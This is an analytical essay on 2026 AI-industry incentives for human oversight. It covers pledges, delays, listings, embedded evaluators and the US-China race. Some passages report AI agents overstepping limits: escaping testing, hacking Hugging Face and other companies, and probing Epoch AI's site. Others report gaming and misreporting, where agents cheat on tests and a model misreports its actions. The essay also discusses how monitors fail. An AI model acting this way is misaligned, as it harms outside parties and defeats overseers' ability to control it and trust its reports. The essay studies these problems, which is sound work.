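The attack hurt OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed its research, paused some internal uses of its new Astra model and delayed the model's release. Members of Congress demanded information and proposed a law that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The cheating also made the test results useless for measuring what the agents could do, which was the purpose of the tests. Not all of this resulted from poor monitoring, since OpenAI also thought Astra might be its first model with "critical"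 hacking abilities, which could have delayed the release anyway.

OpenAI hasn't said how much the incident cost, but a developer doesn't have to lose much for better monitoring to pay for itself. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion, and a monitoring system costing $100 million a year would prevent it. The system pays for itself if such an incident would otherwise happen more than once every ten years. After the attack, Anthropic and Meta found that their own models had also got onto the internet and hacked companies. Those incidents may have cost less, but they suggest that models escape from testing more than once a decade.

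Continuing training after the outage on 4 July seems to have lost the company more than it gained, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Developers presumably fix many faults and carry on without further trouble, and nobody hears about those cases. But the incident does show that a company can badly misjudge the risk when it sees only part of what its agents are doing.

It also showed that close monitoring is hard to achieve. The records were so extensive that the investigators had to use AI models to analyse them. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the models often missed key details or were wrong. OpenAI had also failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. A developer that spends more on monitoring may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if it relies on one AI system to read another's reasoning.

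Outsiders still bear some of the consequences. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses three times.

### What would decide the matter

A company could test whether human approval of an AI's individual actions saves money by randomly assigning similar tasks to three groups, in which people approve every action, a tenth of the actions, or none. It would then compare the costs, including the cost of mistakes that came to light months later. One difficulty is recruiting participants. In February 2026 METR reported that its experiments on programmers' productivity had produced very weak evidence because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to do some of their work without AI. An experiment on oversight would avoid that problem because everyone would have AI, but some people might refuse to approve every step.

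Developers would learn little about rare disasters from such an experiment. Suppose that careful monitoring cuts a developer's chance of a serious escape from 10% to 5% a year. If six developers monitored carefully for two years, there would be a 54% chance that none of them had an escape. Without careful monitoring the chance would still be 28%, so two years without an escape would be weak evidence that the monitoring worked. Developers could learn more by planting harmless test cases among their agents' work and counting how many the monitors and the human reviewers catch. They could also report near misses and how long each incident went undiscovered, which was a week in OpenAI's case.

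To judge whether an owner would gain by letting AI systems choose the next model, it would help to know how often managers reject the systems' recommendations, what evidence they have besides the systems' own reports, and how much revenue they lose by waiting. If managers never disagreed with the systems and couldn't check their reports, their approval would be a formality. If waiting a few weeks lost little revenue, the owner would have no commercial reason to leave the choice to the AI.

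Developers hold most of this information. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that the existing evidence on automated AI research was insufficient and depended on what companies chose to release. METR saw much more at Anthropic than the public can, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, OpenAI restricted Apollo Research's access during a four-month trial so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the company's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect it.

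Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements it published in September. The evaluators could verify how much research Claude leads and how many transcripts reach a person. To judge whether that supervision is worth the money, they would also need to know how much it costs and how much damage it prevents.

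## Evidence from what companies did when caution was costly

Late in 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm competition between AI developers or states might do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's reasons and can revise their answers, over three rounds. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the experts rated the likely severity of competition at 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of the 24 risks. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition was about 17% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). When they assumed that companies and governments would take practical steps against the risks, that estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

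In 2026 the companies repeatedly had to choose between caution and something else they wanted. These choices are most informative about motives when caution required a large sacrifice, because a company with any motive might be cautious when it gives up nothing. An essay about safety may be sincere or may be advertising. Giving up a month of sales is harder to explain as advertising, though the product may have been so flawed that selling it would have lost the company even more. A company that abandons a safety rule also shows that it expected the rule to require a greater sacrifice than it was willing to make.

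### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability, and it committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't introduce them in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause.

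Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but a slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards later models would need. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

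Other statements put more weight on competition. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The policy's own main justification, as Williams and Freund describe it, is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

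Anthropic's open statement that competition made it give up a safety rule is strong evidence of pressure. However, the rule was weaker than many people thought, because since its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. In terms of an assurance game, it has moved from cooperating first to waiting for the other side.

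Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards, which it had found affordable, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was similar. But it dropped a promise about safeguards that might have stopped its business. An account based on incentives predicts this pattern.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, particularly because the new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards. However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke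 its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

The change most relevant to human oversight concerns models that can do AI research. Anthropic had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The February version raised this threshold to a model able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It also made the full explanation a recommendation to the industry instead of a promise. Anthropic's managers kept the power to decide on the next model but no longer had to justify their decision in the same way.

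### September's call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

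Developers then came under more pressure from their own staff. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no developer could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

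On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in AI capabilities without stopping them. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comparison of a pause to braking a car, and of pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He now wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

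He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. The essay therefore required little direct sacrifice from Anthropic, though the company's chief executive had publicly acknowledged that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

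Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Martin. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. Early the next week, shares in AI companies fell. Some investors apparently thought a slowdown might happen and would reduce profits, although the fall could also reflect fear of the technology or of new laws. Martin thinks a slowdown would affect far more than the developers, because AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027.

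OpenAI's delayed listing may be the most expensive cautious act of the year. The company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and it can't raise money from the public until it does. But its agents had just attacked another company and Anthropic was beating it commercially, so it might also have waited because it expected a poor price for its shares.

As another reason for doubt, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to seek the opposite. If developers want limits on their speed, their lobbyists should be asking for those limits too.

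### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slowing down AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint decision to improve chatbots more slowly may look like such an agreement to a subscriber, whatever its purpose. A developer can lawfully slow down alone, but under the race models it often won't. The remedy drawn from those models is a joint slowdown, which may be illegal unless a government requires or permits it.

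Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because no developer needs an exemption to slow down alone or to obey a law that limits everyone's speed. A broad exemption could also protect agreements on prices, or rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

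The lawsuit shows that developers who coordinate a slowdown face a real legal risk. Developers that never wanted to slow down can also use the lawsuit as an excuse.

### The model OpenAI did not release

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, in October. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

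*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. People can supervise an agent less closely only if it does both reliably, so OpenAI was holding back a more autonomous product because it was less fit to work without close supervision.

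This is the clearest case of a developer prioritizing a safety test over a release date. The cancellation was probably a moderate setback for OpenAI. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade. Much of the work on the cancelled model may have helped with the next one.

OpenAI's decision to wait also fits the argument that owners profit from control. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI may have expected to lose less by waiting. A better test of its caution would be a model that customers liked but OpenAI's researchers had reason to distrust.

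### Going public after calling for restraint

Anthropic went public two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The company itself offered about 801 million of these, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

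The new shareholders got little direct power over safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of its directors. On other matters, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Outside investors therefore can't force Anthropic to drop a safety measure. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

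The need for money may constrain Anthropic more than shareholders' votes do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue. The payments are presumably spread over many years, but Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors provide more money, and a long slowdown would threaten both.

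Mowshowitz also finds strong evidence of competitive pressure in what Anthropic tells investors. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads it as having no plan to slow down alone. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so these statements deserve more weight than an essay. Anthropic is telling investors that it can't compete without recursive self-improvement, a process whose full form Amodei wants to prevent, although people could still choose the next model under this plan.

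In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus for the public. The omission is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a prospectus is meant to warn investors.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite a pledge Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

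In answer to the charge of inconsistency, Amodei argues that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by making safety an advantage. When a job candidate turns down other companies because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell them so, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is then encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

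A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can believe that it is the safest, and if four companies each believe this, all four will continue. The listing is therefore consistent with both a desire for profit and a sincere belief that Anthropic should stay ahead.

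### Letting outsiders see

Before 2026, outside experts mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside experts embedded in the company could also check whether its monitoring covers all internal use of a model.

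Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" on the day Amodei's essay appeared. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

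In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models tried to undermine people's control over them or their successors. They would examine whether training encouraged this, whether tests could bring it out, whether it happened during internal use, and whether people could detect it in a model's reasoning.

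By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reports. OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation and says it is providing models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI is providing a lot of material about a narrow part of its work. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the final report, but Apollo kept the right to describe the limits on its access, so the public at least knows about the dispute.

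Giving outsiders access takes some staff time and reduces a developer's secrecy, but it hardly slows research. If OpenAI did narrow the assessment, the need for speed doesn't explain it well. The company may have wanted to start small, protect its secrets from competitors, or keep outsiders from finding something embarrassing. Any of these would be a reason to limit public oversight, but none would lead OpenAI to give up its own control.

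Karpf doubts that full access would be enough. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a developer invites have no such backing. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the developer. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly agrees, warning that the evaluations may achieve little without enough access and resources, or if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

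Evaluators also need developers' staff to talk to them frankly. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

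These accounts don't show whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or angered the company by being too open. A developer can legitimately keep secrets, even from its evaluators. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, outside evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

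### Two proposals for a speed limit

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

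A limit of this kind needs a measure that competitors can check. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had recommended. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI had also published figures showing how its own models' perplexity had changed over time.

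Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. An agent can become much better at hacking or research this way without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

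Both companies gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures. The figures could help each company see whether the other had slowed down, which matters a lot in an assurance game. But neither company has bound itself to a limit on perplexity. Kaplan's objections are reasonable, and a company that wanted to delay any agreement could also raise them.

The second part of Amodei's essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, announced two steps that Anthropic would take alone. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each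 model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay and use what they discover to improve the delayed model.

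The cost to Anthropic depends greatly on which figure is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter growth at 45%. If that rate continued, a six-week setback to all its growth would lower later revenue by about 16%, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. A three-day setback would lower it by about 1%, or $0.2 billion a quarter.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying, since it might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence that serious. The commenter who defended Anthropic's strategy also reported that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is further evidence of sincerity.

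The waiting period is shorter but matters more for oversight of the next model, because it gives people time to examine a system before it helps build its successor. It also applies to each new leading model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued the practice as AI took over its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

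Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects this to delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. He would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

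### What the companies were willing to lose

Ranked roughly by cost, the choices look like this:

| Cautious option | What it would cost the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its pledge to pause | Possibly a pause of unknown length | Dropped the pledge |
| Anthropic postpones its listing | Up to $63 billion of new money, for as long as it waits | Went ahead |
| OpenAI postpones its listing | An unknown amount of new money, for as long as it waits | Postponed it |
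| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month without an upgrade | Held it back |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Between a few days and six weeks of progress | Delayed it |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | Two to four weeks of progress, if it continues | Started an experiment |
| OpenAI gives evaluators employee-like access | Staff time and some secrecy | Gave narrower access |

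Anthropic accepted delays of days or weeks but refused the two options that might have required much larger sacrifices. OpenAI's postponed listing is the main exception, but it is one of the hardest acts to interpret because OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait. OpenAI was also willing to give up a product launch but less willing to let outsiders examine its work, although that would probably have been a smaller sacrifice. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that developers accept delays more readily than outside scrutiny.

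These choices show how much speed and money developers will sacrifice for safety, and how far they will let others check their work. None of them tested whether a company would give up its own control over the next model.

The most informative future evidence would be a long delay by a developer that was falling behind competitors because of it. Anthropic's next training run could provide an early test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay it beyond January if necessary. If a competitor releases a clearly better model and Anthropic still waits for months because embedded evaluators say that its security or alignment isn't good enough, neither advertising nor an ordinary training schedule would explain the decision well. If Anthropic starts the run on time and the evaluators confirm that it met its higher standard, the delay was probably real but did little to weaken its competitive position.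 If it starts the run without meeting that standard because a competitor has pulled ahead, that would be the strongest evidence yet that competition overrides a developer's own judgement about safety.

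## Evidence on whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Developers often warn that if they slow down, China will not, and the US government now tells them the same. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by a race. They could mean that the two countries are competing in AI generally, as they do in cars, that each is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that they are giving up human oversight to get there sooner. Hardly anyone denies the first, but people often treat evidence for it as proof of the other two, which are much stronger claims.

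### What the US government wants to win

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the plan's opening, which declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could achieve all of this without superintelligence. The plan also proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, which a government indifferent to oversight would have little reason to fund.

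Officials don't agree on how close very powerful AI is. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology, a goal that depends more on customers than on superintelligence.

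In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, which it described as AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. This is the clearest official call for a race to something close to superintelligence, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues against it. But the commission can only advise, and private companies still run the leading American projects.

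When the heads of several developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Vice President Vance was milder, telling reporters that the administration was concerned about the risks but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Sacks, who had left office by then, told developers who were afraid of their own models to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

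The government declined to assure developers that their competitors would slow down too. In an assurance game, that can be enough to keep a race going, even though the government did not order anyone to race.

Trump's reasoning is odd for someone worried about losing. At the end of September he said that the race with China had no "second place", but he also explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead allows a developer to be careful. If Trump believes that the United States is "leading by a lot", as he said that day, the "unbelievable growth" he expects from AI explains his reluctance better than fear of China does.

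In June 2026, the US government also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export control law because there was no AI safety law to use. In the same month, Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary for companies. These decisions suggest that the government dislikes general rules but will act against a particular danger, even if an American developer loses sales.

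### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct case of a state pressing a developer about human control began in January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026)).

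Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to drop the exceptions. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic considers decisions about individual operations the military's job and did not claim a say in them. It argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for weapons that operate without people, and it offered to help the Pentagon improve the technology. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the military wanted weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. If he was right, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting an exception for such weapons, and the dispute was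 mainly about whether a company may set limits for the military.

A federal appeals court ruled two to one in September that the US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In a separate case, a California judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

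The case shows that a state will punish a developer for insisting on a limit to autonomy, and other developers will have noticed that pressure. However, the Pentagon wanted full control of the systems, as the argument about power predicts. The dispute also concerned the use of existing models, not whether to let AI systems choose their successors. Excluding a leading American supplier would also be hard to reconcile with trying to win a race to superintelligence.

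Hegseth made a broader and more worrying statement when he ordered the military to adopt AI in many of its systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This shows a senior official openly accepting less reliable control in exchange for speed. He was talking about military AI in general, but the same reasoning would apply more strongly if he thought a rival was about to build superintelligence.

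### What China is trying to build

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The believer cited several strong statements as evidence. In 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, stressed the development of "artificial general intelligence". Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI," and Alibaba's chief executive called AGI his company's ultimate goal.

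The sceptic pointed out that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many kinds of task. An article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term that way a few months after the Politburo meeting. The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round, but asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters at the time. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government.

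More recent plans support the sceptical view that China is not racing to superintelligence. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording is more cautious than one would expect from a state racing to build it. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete mostly on efficiency, getting people to use their models, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots.

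Announced AI spending is also much higher in the United States than in China. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $163 billion each. Alibaba's plan of early 2025, which ChinaTalk called the largest private investment in AI infrastructure in Chinese history, was $17.5 billion a year. The Bank of China promised about $28 billion a year for five years, but that money is for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials.

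In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months on all of the Huawei site. This gap would be a disadvantage in a race to superintelligence, although China could combine several sites, and better algorithms can make up for some missing chips.

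China's lack of computing power may reflect American export controls more than Chinese intentions, so how Beijing treats the chips it can buy is better evidence of those intentions. The United States has allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-best class of AI chip. China responded by making its companies seek approval to buy it, to protect its own chip industry. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expected superintelligence to decide the world's future within two or three years would presumably buy every chip it could. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a competition lasting decades, in which depending on American chips would be a weakness.

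A Chinese company could still pursue superintelligence without a national plan, as the American developers do. Graylin estimates in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind the best American ones, down from 12 to 14 months. He advised American companies in China for decades and favours cooperation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat. American officials can reasonably worry about what DeepSeek might build, even if the Chinese government hasn't ordered it.

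### Whether there is anything to win

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that "race" is the wrong word because a race has a finish line, such as the Moon landing, while a country that leads in AI has to keep its lead. In their view, the only way to win permanently would be to conquer the rival, or to destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever. They think anyone who wants this should say so openly.

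Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, then training their own models on the answers. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those leads to factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than algorithms.

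Those who believe in a decisive strategic advantage have a good answer to this. If AI made research ten times as fast, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, even a four-month delay could matter a great deal. Leaks would then protect a follower only if copying sped up too. Arbel and Tokson replied in May that technologies usually show diminishing returns and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. That may turn out to be right, but METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so diminishing returns have not yet set in there.

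Others want the United States to keep its lead but don't believe the race has an end. Bessent argues that American developers need to stay ahead because a lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. That is a reason for good defences and tight security, but not for building a system that its own developer can't control, which would be more dangerous to Americans than a Chinese hacking tool.

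Arbel and Tokson's title also claims more than they show. They make a good case that the race has no lasting prize and is not worth running, but countries can still run a pointless race. They themselves argue that belief in the race may create it, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. As a small example, Transformer reports that when the White House published its plan to win the race, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it had become much harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. The American missile build-up showed that a false belief in a race can have lasting effects.

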